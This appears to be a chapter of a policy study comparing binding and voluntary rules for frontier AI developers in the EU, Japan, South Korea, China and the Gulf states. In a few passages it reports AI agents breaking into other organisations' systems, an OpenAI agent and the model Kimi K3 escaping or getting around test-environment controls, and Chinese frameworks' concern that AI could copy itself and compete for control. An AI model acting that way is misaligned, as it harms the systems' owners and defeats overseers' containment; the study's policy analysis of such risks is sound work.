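Germany and Japan are the two largest coordinated market economies, but frontier AI developers face very different rules in each. A company that sells an advanced model in Germany must test it, reduce its most serious risks and report accidents, and can be fined heavily if it does not. In Japan the same company has no enforceable duty to do any of this. However, the rules that apply in Germany are EU rules, which governments of every economic type helped to make, so this is not a simple comparison of two coordinated economies.

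### What the AI Act requires of developers

The AI Act has two levels of duty for general-purpose models. At the lower level, every provider must document its model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

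The higher level covers models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, although a developer can try to show that its model is an exception. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to do four things:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
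- assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model against theft and cyberattack.

These duties are binding but leave developers a good deal of discretion. Schwab and colleagues point out that a developer does not have to involve an outside tester. Article 55 also requires developers to report incidents "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline, so it is hard to say when a company is late.

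Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine a model and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of $2 billion would risk a fine of about $60 million under the EU's law, compared with $1 million per violation under California's.

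### The Code of Practice

The Act describes these duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts wrote the Code with comments from about a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

Some of the detail concerns how a company organises itself. Under Commitment 8, a developer must assign four responsibilities that Article 55 does not mention: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. It must also give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted to interpreting this commitment and includes a checklist for developers.

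Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers that sign can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show compliance in some other way. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. When the Code came out, Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

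Following the Code does not guarantee that the Commission will find a developer compliant, because the Code does not confer a "presumption of conformity", the legal benefit of following an official European technical standard. Schwab and colleagues note that no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. The EU's most detailed safety rules for frontier AI are therefore soft law, although the duty they help developers meet is binding.

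### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment mainly postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, though news reports often described it simply as a delay to the Act. It also gave providers of generative AI systems already on the market until December 2, 2026, to start marking their output as AI-generated. It did not change the duties on model developers or the Commission's powers over them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had made the same distinction while the bill was under negotiation.

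The table gives the main dates after the amendment.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on practices such as harmful manipulation |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on developers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those developers, and rules on labelling AI content |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, and the marking duty for generative AI systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
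| August 2, 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The Omnibus made two smaller changes that affect frontier developers. First, the Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by a formal legal act, which could have given the code general validity across the EU. It now only publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate. Second, the Commission, through its AI Office, gained supervisory powers. It already had sole responsibility for supervising general-purpose models, and it now also supervises most AI systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the underlying model's developer. Previously, the two had to be the same company.

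So far the European Commission has preferred talking with developers to giving them orders. During the first year, before it could impose fines, it expected them to "informally collaborate" with the AI Office's technical staff, according to Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the Commission's guidance. The Commission still calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where those dialogues fail.

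It has begun to use the formal powers too. The AI Office sent its first official requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, when asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Act was not yet fully enforced, however, because its high-risk duties will not apply until 2027 and 2028.

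By October the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about cases where their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story, adds that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. One possible reason is that the OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment, and the Act largely excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market.

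### Did coordinated capitalism produce the Act?

Defenders of the constraint assumption, that coordinated economies accept more limits on business, could cite the AI Act as their clearest evidence. Germany, the EU's largest economy, is the standard example of a coordinated economy, and the EU has the strictest binding duties on AI developers.

But coordinated economies could not have passed the Act by themselves. Hall and Soskice classify only seven of the 27 member states as coordinated. Ireland is liberal, France and four others are ambiguous, and the other 14 are not on their list. The Act needed the support of at least 15 governments representing 65 percent of the EU's population, as well as a majority in the European Parliament. The seven coordinated economies have just under a third of the population, which is too little even to block a law. Representatives of all 27 governments approved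 the text in February 2024, after hard bargaining in which France and Germany resisted strict rules for models.

Comparing similar countries inside and outside the EU supports the same conclusion. Ireland and the United Kingdom are both liberal economies with a common-law tradition, but binding duties on model developers apply only in Ireland. Austria and Switzerland are both coordinated economies, but such duties apply only in Austria. EU membership accounts for the difference in both pairs, though this is partly true by definition because EU law applies in every member state. Still, if economic type had a strong effect of its own, one might expect Switzerland and Japan to have written similar duties without the EU, and neither has.

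The Omnibus is better evidence for Hall and Soskice, who expect governments in international negotiations to protect whatever gives their firms an advantage. For Germany, that includes machine-building. The Omnibus exempts AI in machinery from most of the Act. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements to the EU's separate law on machines, to apply by August 2028. Lawmakers did not change the duties on model developers. This result would have suited a government that wanted to protect manufacturers and had little reason to protect American developers.

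That does not show that Germany obtained it. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that disagreement about the list of regulated products delayed a deal expected in April 2026, but does not say which governments disagreed. Italy, which Hall and Soskice do not class as coordinated, also has a large machine-building industry. The simpler explanation, that governments regulate their existing industries lightly, fits the evidence just as well.

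### A market to unify and little money to spend

A rival explanation starts from the EU's treaties, which let it legislate only on certain grounds. The AI Act and the Omnibus rest mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely between members. If France and Poland required different safety tests for AI models, a developer would have to satisfy both, and a single EU rule would remove that obstacle.

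In 2000 the German government persuaded the EU's Court of Justice to annul a ban on tobacco advertising, on the grounds that the ban did too little to improve the single market. EU lawmakers therefore cannot pass a safety law just because they think it would save lives, but must also connect it to trade.

The Act's market basis explains several features that the type of economy does not. As one would expect of a market law, its rules for models apply when a company, European or foreign, places a model on the market, and they allow officials to withdraw or recall the model, as they can with a dangerous toy. The market basis also helps explain why the Act covers so little of what happens before release.

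However, while the single market can explain the form of the EU's specific duties for developers of general-purpose models, it cannot explain why Europe's politicians wanted them. The treaty gave the EU the same power to legislate in April 2021, when the Commission proposed an AI Act without those duties. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations that ended in December 2023.

In *The Rise of the Regulatory State in Europe* (1994), the political scientist Giandomenico Majone offered a reason why the European Commission turns to regulation. The EU's budget is only about 1 percent of its members' combined national income, so the Commission can't gain much influence by spending. Regulation costs the Commission little because companies pay most of the cost of complying with it. An ambitious Commission will therefore propose rules. A national government seeking influence could instead subsidise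 a domestic developer, buy its products or take a share in it.

Majone wrote almost thirty years before frontier models existed, so he could not have fitted his theory to the AI Act. The theory also explains the unusual combination in the Omnibus, which gave companies more time to comply while adding to the Commission's responsibilities. Its weakness is that it predicts rules on almost any subject where the treaties permit them. A forecaster using it would have correctly predicted the AI Act, but not whether the EU would regulate models, their uses or both.

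Majone's account and the constraint assumption both predict binding EU rules, so the Act alone cannot be evidence for one over the other. Japan is a better test because it is a coordinated economy with a full national budget and no single market to build.

### Japan's law without penalties

Japan also has an AI statute, the AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025 and which took full effect that September. It created a headquarters of cabinet ministers, led by the prime minister, to draw up a national AI plan. Companies that develop or use AI commercially must cooperate with government policy, but the Act contains no penalty for those that do not. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and then give companies guidance and advice. The Act does not let it order a safety test or take a model off the market.

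The cabinet approved the first basic plan under the Act in December 2025. The plan's stated goal is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. It combines wider use of AI, support for domestic models and a stronger government AI safety institute, which evaluates models but cannot compel developers to change them.

Schwab and colleagues found 25 Japanese provisions relevant to general-purpose AI, none of them binding law. The AI Promotion Act does not contradict this finding, because it covers AI in general and sets no enforceable duty for developers of general-purpose models. Though not binding, the provisions cover all four areas the study examined, from risk assessment to incident reporting.

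The strictest Japanese rules apply to what the government buys. A 2026 guideline on the procurement and use of generative AI requires suppliers to complete check sheets and undergo tests. Officials verify a system before it goes into use and again after a major update to the model. A developer that refused to provide test results for a chatbot would lose a ministry's contract but could still sell the same chatbot to banks and schools in Japan. In the EU, a developer of a model with systemic risk must meet the safety duties whoever the customer is.

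### Guidance that firms treat as an order

A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". In the expert's example, officials were screening telecommunications suppliers on national security grounds. The ministry issued only guidance and named no company, but everyone knew which supplier it meant. Schwab and colleagues conclude that Japan's lack of binding law does not necessarily mean a lack of compulsion, and that their method would have missed this without the interview.

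Chalmers Johnson described this in the steel industry of the 1960s, but scholars disagree about why companies complied. Johnson emphasised leverage, such as the ministry's control over Sumitomo Metals' coal imports. The legal scholar John Haley argued in *Authority without Power* (1991) that Japanese officials had wide responsibilities but weak powers to compel anyone, so they had to negotiate and often asked only for what an industry was prepared to accept.

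The law has since given companies more protection. In 1985 Japan's Supreme Court ruled on a case in which Tokyo officials had held back a building permit while urging the developer to settle a dispute with neighbours. The court held that officials could delay the permit while the developer was cooperating, but not after it had clearly refused. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 states that guidance depends on voluntary cooperation and forbids officials to treat a company worse for ignoring it.

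Both accounts suggest that guidance will be weaker for frontier AI than it was for steel. If companies obey because they need something from a ministry, an American developer with few operations in Japan has less reason to obey than a Japanese telecommunications company that depends on licences. Guidance will rarely make a developer do anything burdensome if companies obey because officials ask only for what the industry accepts. The evidence is limited, since the claim that guidance means "obey" rests on one interview and the telecommunications example concerns a sector with many older ties to government.

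This kind of obedience also occurs outside coordinated economies. Schwab and colleagues report similar behaviour in the United Arab Emirates and Chile. Banks in the United Arab Emirates follow their regulator's AI guidance because they could lose their licences. In Chile, chatbots on commercial websites began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency recommended it. In all three cases, an official body has some continuing influence over the companies, but the economies are not all of the same type.

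### South Korea as an outside check

South Korea is not one of the seven governments considered here, but it is a useful comparison with Japan. Hall and Soskice did not classify it. Some scholars see it as coordinated because large family-controlled business groups dominate its economy, while others emphasise the state's role in directing investment. Amable puts it with Japan in his Asian type. The South Korean state has also long steered industry through credit and informal guidance. If either the type of economy or this tradition of state guidance determined whether AI rules are binding, South Korea's rules should resemble Japan's.

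The coordinated market economies of the European Union and Japan do not regulate alike. South Korea's Framework Act on AI took effect in January 2026, along with an Enforcement Decree that supplies the details. Schwab and colleagues found that South Korea was the only one of their twenty jurisdictions, apart from the EU, to have written binding duties for developers of general-purpose models.

The study is inconsistent about whether Article 30 of the Act obliges developers to evaluate their models. The text parliament passed does not. Article 30 covers government support for voluntary testing and certification, and it asks companies that provide "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in health care or hiring, to make efforts to obtain certification in advance. A company that tries and fails has not broken the law. Schwab and colleagues relied partly on AI-assisted translation from Korean,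 which may explain the confusion, because the Korean phrase for "must make efforts" has the same grammatical ending as one that imposes a full duty.

The binding duty, in Article 32, applies to the most powerful AI systems, which the Decree defines by three conditions, including training with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The Act does not specifically require adversarial testing, as the EU's does, though a company could hardly assess the risks of a new model without testing it. It also does not name risks such as biological weapons and loss of control.

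The penalties are also very small. If a company breaks Article 32, the ministry can order it to stop or correct the violation, which makes the duty binding. Only a company that ignores the order faces a fine, of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), a minor sum for a large developer. The ministry announced that it would impose no fines for at least the first year.

South Korea is also evidence against Majone's explanation as a general account of AI rules. Its government subsidises AI companies but passed a binding AI law anyway. A small budget may help explain why the EU regulates so much, but a government can regulate AI developers without having one.

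### What Germany and Japan have in common

The table compares the rules for developers in the EU with those in Japan and South Korea. The EU column also applies to Germany, which has no binding rules of its own for AI models.

| Question | EU, including Germany | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rule binding? | Yes | No | Yes, with very small fines |
| Does it fall on the developer? | Yes | Only through guidance and government contracts | Yes |
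| Does it apply before release? | Partly | For systems the government buys | Yes, throughout the system's life |
| Who checks compliance? | Developers, supervised by the AI Office | Developers, and ministries as buyers | Developers, who report to a ministry |
| Can anyone stop a model? | Yes, the Commission | Not under the AI Promotion Act | A ministry can order a company to stop a violation |

Germany and Japan are both coordinated market economies, but this does not predict whether their AI rules are binding. Developers have binding duties in Germany under EU law, but not in Japan. Neither country imposes such duties through national law, though probably for different reasons. Germany had little reason to duplicate the EU's duties, whereas Japan's parliament was free to impose its own and chose not to. A German government outside the EU might also have chosen not to impose them, but nobody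 can observe that case.

Hall and Soskice's theory gives a clearer prediction about how governments negotiate the details. In a coordinated economy, industry associations should help write the standards and check that companies follow them. For high-risk systems, the AI Act works roughly like this. The Commission asks European standards organisations, in which companies and national standards bodies take part, to write the technical requirements. But the standards were late, which is one reason the European Parliament and Council gave for postponing the high-risk duties.

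The EU handles frontier models differently. Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice, each developer decided for itself whether to sign, and the AI Office now discusses compliance directly with developers. No association negotiates for the industry or checks its members. This resembles British and American practice more than German wage bargaining. Japan's government, like Britain's, tests models with the agreement of individual developers, although Schwab and colleagues could have missed an agreement within Japanese industry.

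European and Japanese officials both try persuasion before compulsion, but this isn't specific to coordinated economies, because regulators in liberal economies do it too. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which drew heavily on American and Australian experience, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommended starting with persuasion and escalating only when it fails. The EU and Japan also differ greatly in what happens after persuasion fails. The Commission can impose a fine or order a recall, while a Japanese ministry has only the influence that its contracts, licences and relationships give it.

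## Do state-led economies regulate alike in China and the Gulf?

China and the Gulf monarchies both direct large sums into AI, but their formal rules for AI companies differ greatly. In China, a company needs a regulator's acceptance before it can offer a chatbot to the public. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have no equivalent check, although each state owns much of its AI industry and can instruct it directly. The rules differ most on information, because the Chinese check mostly concerns what a model says. Both China and the Gulf states rely mainly on guidance for catastrophic risks, such as people losing control of a model or using one to make a biological weapon.

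### One rule for each use

China's 2017 AI plan set deadlines for regulation as well as growth. It aimed for a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 1 trillion yuan by 2030. It also called for ethical norms in some areas by 2020, and for the first AI laws and a system for assessing AI's safety by 2025.

The government has not passed a general AI law. Instead, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has worked with other agencies to write separate rules for particular uses:

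- **Recommendation algorithms (in force since March 2022).** Platforms must let users switch off personalised recommendations and must promote "mainstream" values. If an algorithm could influence public opinion, the company must file its details with the CAC within ten working days of starting the service.
- **Synthetic media (January 2023).** Companies must label realistic fakes and verify users' identities. Some duties also fall on companies that supply the technology to others.
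- **Generative AI (August 2023).** Services open to the public must not produce prohibited content, such as calls to overthrow the state, and must respect privacy and intellectual property.
- **Labelling (September 2025).** AI-generated content must carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data.

Chinese regulators have since continued in the same way, for example by banning AI partners for minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that follows Chinese AI safety policy. A weakness of this method, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, is that new uses of AI may appear before anyone has written a rule for them. Several departments also supervise the same companies, which can raise the cost of complying.

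### What happens before a launch

The generative AI rules require a security assessment and a filing for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The process has four steps:

1. The company tests its model or hires an assessor to do so. Guidelines that China's main cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued in 2024 list 31 risks, and the company needs at least 2,000 test questions to cover them.
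2. People check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90 percent must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must decline at least 95 percent of the questions that it ought to refuse.
3. The company sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with details of its training data and its list of blocked keywords. Officials can run their own tests before they pass the file to Beijing.
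4. If the CAC accepts the service, it adds it to a public list.

The rules describe this as a filing, but it works much like a licence, because companies wait for acceptance before they launch. By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted 302 services. A business that builds on an accepted model goes through a simpler local registration. The 2024 guidelines also tell companies to build only on accepted models, which in practice has kept American models out.

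The check has large gaps for frontier AI. The generative AI rules exempt research and any use inside a company, so a developer can train a model and use it on its own projects without filing anything. The rules also may not cover a developer that only publishes a model's weights, because that is not obviously offering a service.

The pass mark also shows that the test was designed for rude or politically awkward answers rather than dangerous ones. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That may be reasonable when officials can punish the company later, but it would make little sense for instructions on spreading a virus, where one answer could be enough to cause an outbreak.

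### Catastrophic risk in guidance

Chinese officials take catastrophic risk seriously, at least in published documents. The AI Safety Governance Framework, published under the CAC's guidance in September 2024, stated that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The September 2025 version added that a sudden leap in intelligence could come first, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats that version as a statement of what Chinese technical experts and policy advisers think, and reports growing concern about both loss of control and the misuse of open-source models. TC260 published a third version in September 2026.

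These frameworks create no enforceable duties, and binding law has changed much less. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that the revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time but adds no new legal requirements. It also describes new guidelines for responding to AI emergencies, which mention frontier risks only briefly.

The most specific rules so far concern agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Straits Times reports that joint guidelines from May 2026 call on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and state that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. TC260 has also proposed eight standards for agents, but Concordia AI notes that the report proposing them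 is mostly about more immediate problems, such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools.

In April 2026 TC260 listed agent safety and "AI safety guardrails" among its six priorities for the year (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*). One draft standard would sort AI applications into five security levels, and the risks it lists include physical safety and influence on how people think (China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*). Because it classifies uses of AI, the draft could miss a dangerous model that nobody had yet put to a risky use. Chinese authorities have also begun building a safety benchmark for large models, which Chen links to worries about data leaks and false answers (*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, 2026).

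In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls of a British test environment. Testing it with questions about prohibited content would not have revealed this ability.

Courts may fill part of the gap. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) summarises an opinion in which the Supreme People's Court took a fault-based approach to harm from generative AI software, so a victim has to show both that harm occurred and that the provider was at fault. According to the official commentary, the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer and provider owe compared with its user. A court might therefore hold it against a developer if it ignored well-known official guidance on agents. But liability comes after the harm, so it would be of little use after a catastrophe.

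### Growth and strictness

The Chinese government has tightened and loosened its rules several times. It wrote the rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media during or soon after its 2020–2022 campaign against large internet companies. The draft rules on generative AI were just as strict. But by mid-2023 the economy was recovering poorly from the pandemic and ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind, and the CAC and six other agencies softened the draft considerably.

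| Subject | Draft of April 2023 | Final rules of July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI to serve the public | Public services only, with research and internal use exempt |
| Accuracy | Output must be true and accurate | Companies must take effective steps to improve accuracy |
| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months | Correct the problem, with no fixed deadline |
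| If no other law applies | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan, or suspension | Warnings, or suspension in serious cases |

The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025. In August 2025 it launched the AI Plus initiative to spread AI through science, industry, consumer services and government. It aims for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. Local officials who must meet such targets have a reason to approve new services quickly. In October 2025 the Communist Party published proposals for the 2026–2030 plan that continue AI Plus but also call for better laws and ethical rules on AI.

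China's government became stricter again in 2026. In August a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into a broader AI law. By October the government had introduced export controls on AI, though Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* concluded that these did not mean the end of open-weight models.

In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes a cycle in which Chinese regulators neglect an industry, crack down on it and then ease off once the damage becomes clear. The changes up to 2025 fit this account well. It is hard to test, though, because it predicts both tightening and easing without specifying when each will come. The growth explanation is more specific, since it predicts easing whenever the economy is weak. It is less convincing for 2026, when the government added controls even though it still wanted AI to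 raise growth. More capable models probably mattered more that year. In September the state security minister named Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times.

Growth has also affected China's content rules and its frontier safety rules differently. The government softened its content rules but kept the check before launch, and it has yet to impose a comparable check for catastrophic risk. It seems to steer developers on information but not, so far, on frontier safety. The goals of Chinese AI policy have been consistent since 2017, but how strictly officials pursue them has changed, so CERRE's description of the policy as consistent is only partly true.

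### Many Emirati principles and few duties

Schwab and colleagues found 32 provisions relevant to general-purpose AI in the UAE, more than in Japan or South Korea. Fifteen concern evaluating models or verifying claims about them, and two concern large-scale risks. None requires anyone to report a serious incident.

Emirati documents address catastrophic risk directly. Schwab and colleagues collected prohibitions on loss of control across twenty jurisdictions, and nearly three quarters of them are Emirati. One example is the principle that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. But most of the Emirati prohibitions appear in ethics documents that use the word "should", so a company can ignore them without breaking the law.

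The two binding provisions come from the data protection rules of the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone. They ban certain commercial uses of autonomous systems that handle personal data unless the system meets conditions, including some about human control. Accredited bodies can certify that a system meets these conditions. A bank in the zone might therefore need a certificate to use an AI system for risky decisions about its customers, but a developer elsewhere in Dubai would not need one for a model that could help hackers attack a power station.

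The UAE's central bank can also put indirect pressure on AI developers through banks, which follow its guidance to keep their licences. According to Schwab and colleagues, its 2026 guidance asks banks and other licensed firms to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. A developer that wants banks as customers would have to cooperate, but only on what the guidance covers.

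On June 14, 2026, the UAE announced a federal Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority* explains that it merges three existing bodies, reports to the cabinet and will propose laws, set standards and ensure compliance "across federal entities". It will also lead the national AI strategy. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority*, the cabinet had decided in April to move half of the federal government's services and operations to AI agents within two years. The authority therefore has to both promote rapid AI adoption and supervise it.

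Sources disagree about the powers of the UAE's new federal authority for AI and data. Schwab and colleagues classify it as a body that can enforce rules, but the law firm Al Tamimi & Company's *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data* treats its rulemaking and enforcement powers as an open question. The announcement better supports the law firm's reading, since the only compliance role it mentions concerns government bodies. The UAE also has no general AI law for the authority to enforce. Even its 2021 data protection law still lacked implementing regulations and a clear supervisor for private companies when the authority was created, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026).

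Saudi Arabia set up a similar body much earlier. The Saudi Data and AI Authority, founded in 2019, enforces a binding data protection law, but its 2023 ethics principles and 2024 generative AI guidelines are voluntary. In April 2025 the Saudi communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would let foreign governments and companies keep data in Saudi data centres under the law of another country. Saudi Arabia would thus attract customers partly by exempting them from its own rules.

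### The state as owner

Gulf governments can also control AI companies through ownership. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, has the state fund Mubadala among its shareholders. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs both G42 and MGX, the state investment fund that Mubadala and G42 founded in 2024. He also chairs Abu Dhabi's council for AI and advanced technology, which Schwab and colleagues list as one of the few specialised AI bodies in their sample with enforcement powers.

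Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the country's sovereign wealth fund. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched the company in May 2025 and chairs both. Humain builds data centres and develops Arabic-language models.

An owner can stop a model's release without a statute. If G42's engineers found that a new model could help someone design a virus, the company's chairman could cancel the release with a phone call. But he could also release it anyway, and no outsider would have a right to know about the danger. Shareholders of G42 or Humain want the company to grow, and nobody can overrule an owner who is also the regulator.

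Ownership also gives less control over foreign developers. MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, but as a minority shareholder it cannot set their safety policies. OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate Stargate UAE, a group of data centres that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi. The state can influence both companies as their landlord, partner and electricity supplier. This gives it considerable leverage over the data centres, but less over a model that OpenAI trained in the United States.

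### American licences for Gulf chips

The most demanding rules for Gulf AI companies may come from the United States. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to send advanced AI chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The department wanted to keep China from obtaining the chips or renting their computing power. It can refuse a licence or set conditions on who uses the chips, how the owner protects them and what the owner must report. A company that breaks the conditions risks penalties and, more importantly, losing its next delivery of chips.

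The leverage works even before a licence is granted. G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies and began removing Chinese equipment while seeking closer ties with American suppliers. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, under a security agreement that the American and Emirati governments supported.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to strict security and reporting requirements. Reuters had reported in May that a preliminary agreement could give the UAE 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. On those figures, the first approval covered about a third of what G42 hoped to get in one year. Approving chips in instalments lets American officials check how a company has behaved before they allow more.

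These conditions are, in effect, binding regulation by another country. They apply before a data centre opens, and American officials rather than Emirati or Saudi ones decide whether a company has complied. But they are meant to keep China from getting the chips and do not protect the public from a dangerous model. A Gulf company that kept its computers secure and served only approved customers could train a model without testing it for biological risks.

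Export controls could also cover models. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Trump administration abandoned it that May, days before companies would have had to comply. The US also uses its power over Gulf AI for commercial aims. As part of the same deal, the UAE agreed to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it builds at home.

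### China and the Gulf on the five questions

The table separates China's content rules from its approach to catastrophic risk because a single column would make China look stricter on frontier safety than it is.

| Question | China: content | China: catastrophic risk | Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rule binding? | Yes | Mostly guidance | Only in narrow areas, such as data protection |
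| Does it fall on the developer? | On whoever offers the service, usually the developer | Guidance addresses developers | Through ownership, or indirectly through customers |
| Does it apply before release? | Yes, before a public launch | No specific duty | For some uses in Dubai's financial centre |
| Who checks compliance? | The company, then the CAC | Developers, who may hire outside assessors | Companies and sector regulators, with US officials checking chips |
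| Can anyone stop a model? | Yes, the CAC can refuse or suspend a service | Probably, through the same powers | The state can stop a company it owns |

Saudi Arabia, like the UAE, places no binding duty on AI developers, as industrial policy theory predicted. State capacity theory predicted that Chinese and Gulf officials could stop a model even without a law. This is hard to confirm because Chinese officials have laws they can use. In 2024, for example, a regulator in Chongqing made an AI writing website suspend its writing tool for 15 days over prohibited content.

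There is better evidence that Chinese officials can direct companies informally in other matters. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC had told the largest technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. No published law banned the purchase. Officials could presumably ask a developer to hold back a model in the same way.

### Why the formal rules differ

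One possible reason is the Chinese Communist Party's need to control information, which accounts for much of the detail in China's rules, including the duty to file services that could sway public opinion, the list of blocked keywords and the exemption for models that the public cannot use. But the Gulf monarchies also restrict speech, so this need cannot by itself explain why their rules differ from China's. The Gulf monarchies restrict speech mostly through media and cybercrime laws that punish whoever publishes the content. In September 2025, for example, the UAE's media regulator warned that using AI to depict national symbols or public figures without approval would break existing rules. That warning covers the person who makes the content, whereas Chinese rules also cover the company whose model produced it.

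The Gulf governments have a reason for restraint because they depend on foreign technology. Their data centres need American chips, and their most capable services come from American developers, which could stay away if the rules were burdensome. China has enough domestic developers to supply its own market, so the CAC can refuse foreign models and the public will still have domestic ones. Yet the EU and South Korea also rely heavily on American chips and models, and both have binding duties for developers. The EU's market of about 450 million consumers gives it bargaining power, but South Korea has only about 50 million. Dependence probably makes strict rules riskier for a small market, but not impossible.

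The third reason, that an owner can direct a company without using the law, fits the contrast best. Most of China's leading developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are private, and hundreds of companies offer AI services to the public. Officials cannot supervise each one personally, so they need written rules and a standard procedure. The UAE and Saudi Arabia each have only a handful of important developers, and the ruling families can reach them directly.

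State ownership does not always replace law. China Mobile, which the Chinese state owns, put its Jiutian model through the same filing process as private companies. Chinese officials also hold small stakes with special rights in some private internet companies, including a ByteDance subsidiary, and still regulate them. In the Gulf, state ownership explains why a government might not need a law for its own companies, but not why it has none for foreign developers.

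It is also unclear whether Gulf owners use their power to make AI safer. G42 signed the voluntary safety commitments that leading developers made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, and in February 2025 it published a plan for handling models with dangerous biological or cyber capabilities. It may have done so because its owners asked, because its American partners expected it or because its managers thought it sensible. Private instructions leave no public record, so researchers who compare published rules cannot tell whether a government steers its companies firmly or leaves them alone.

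## Does France's industrial policy explain its stance on EU rules for AI models?

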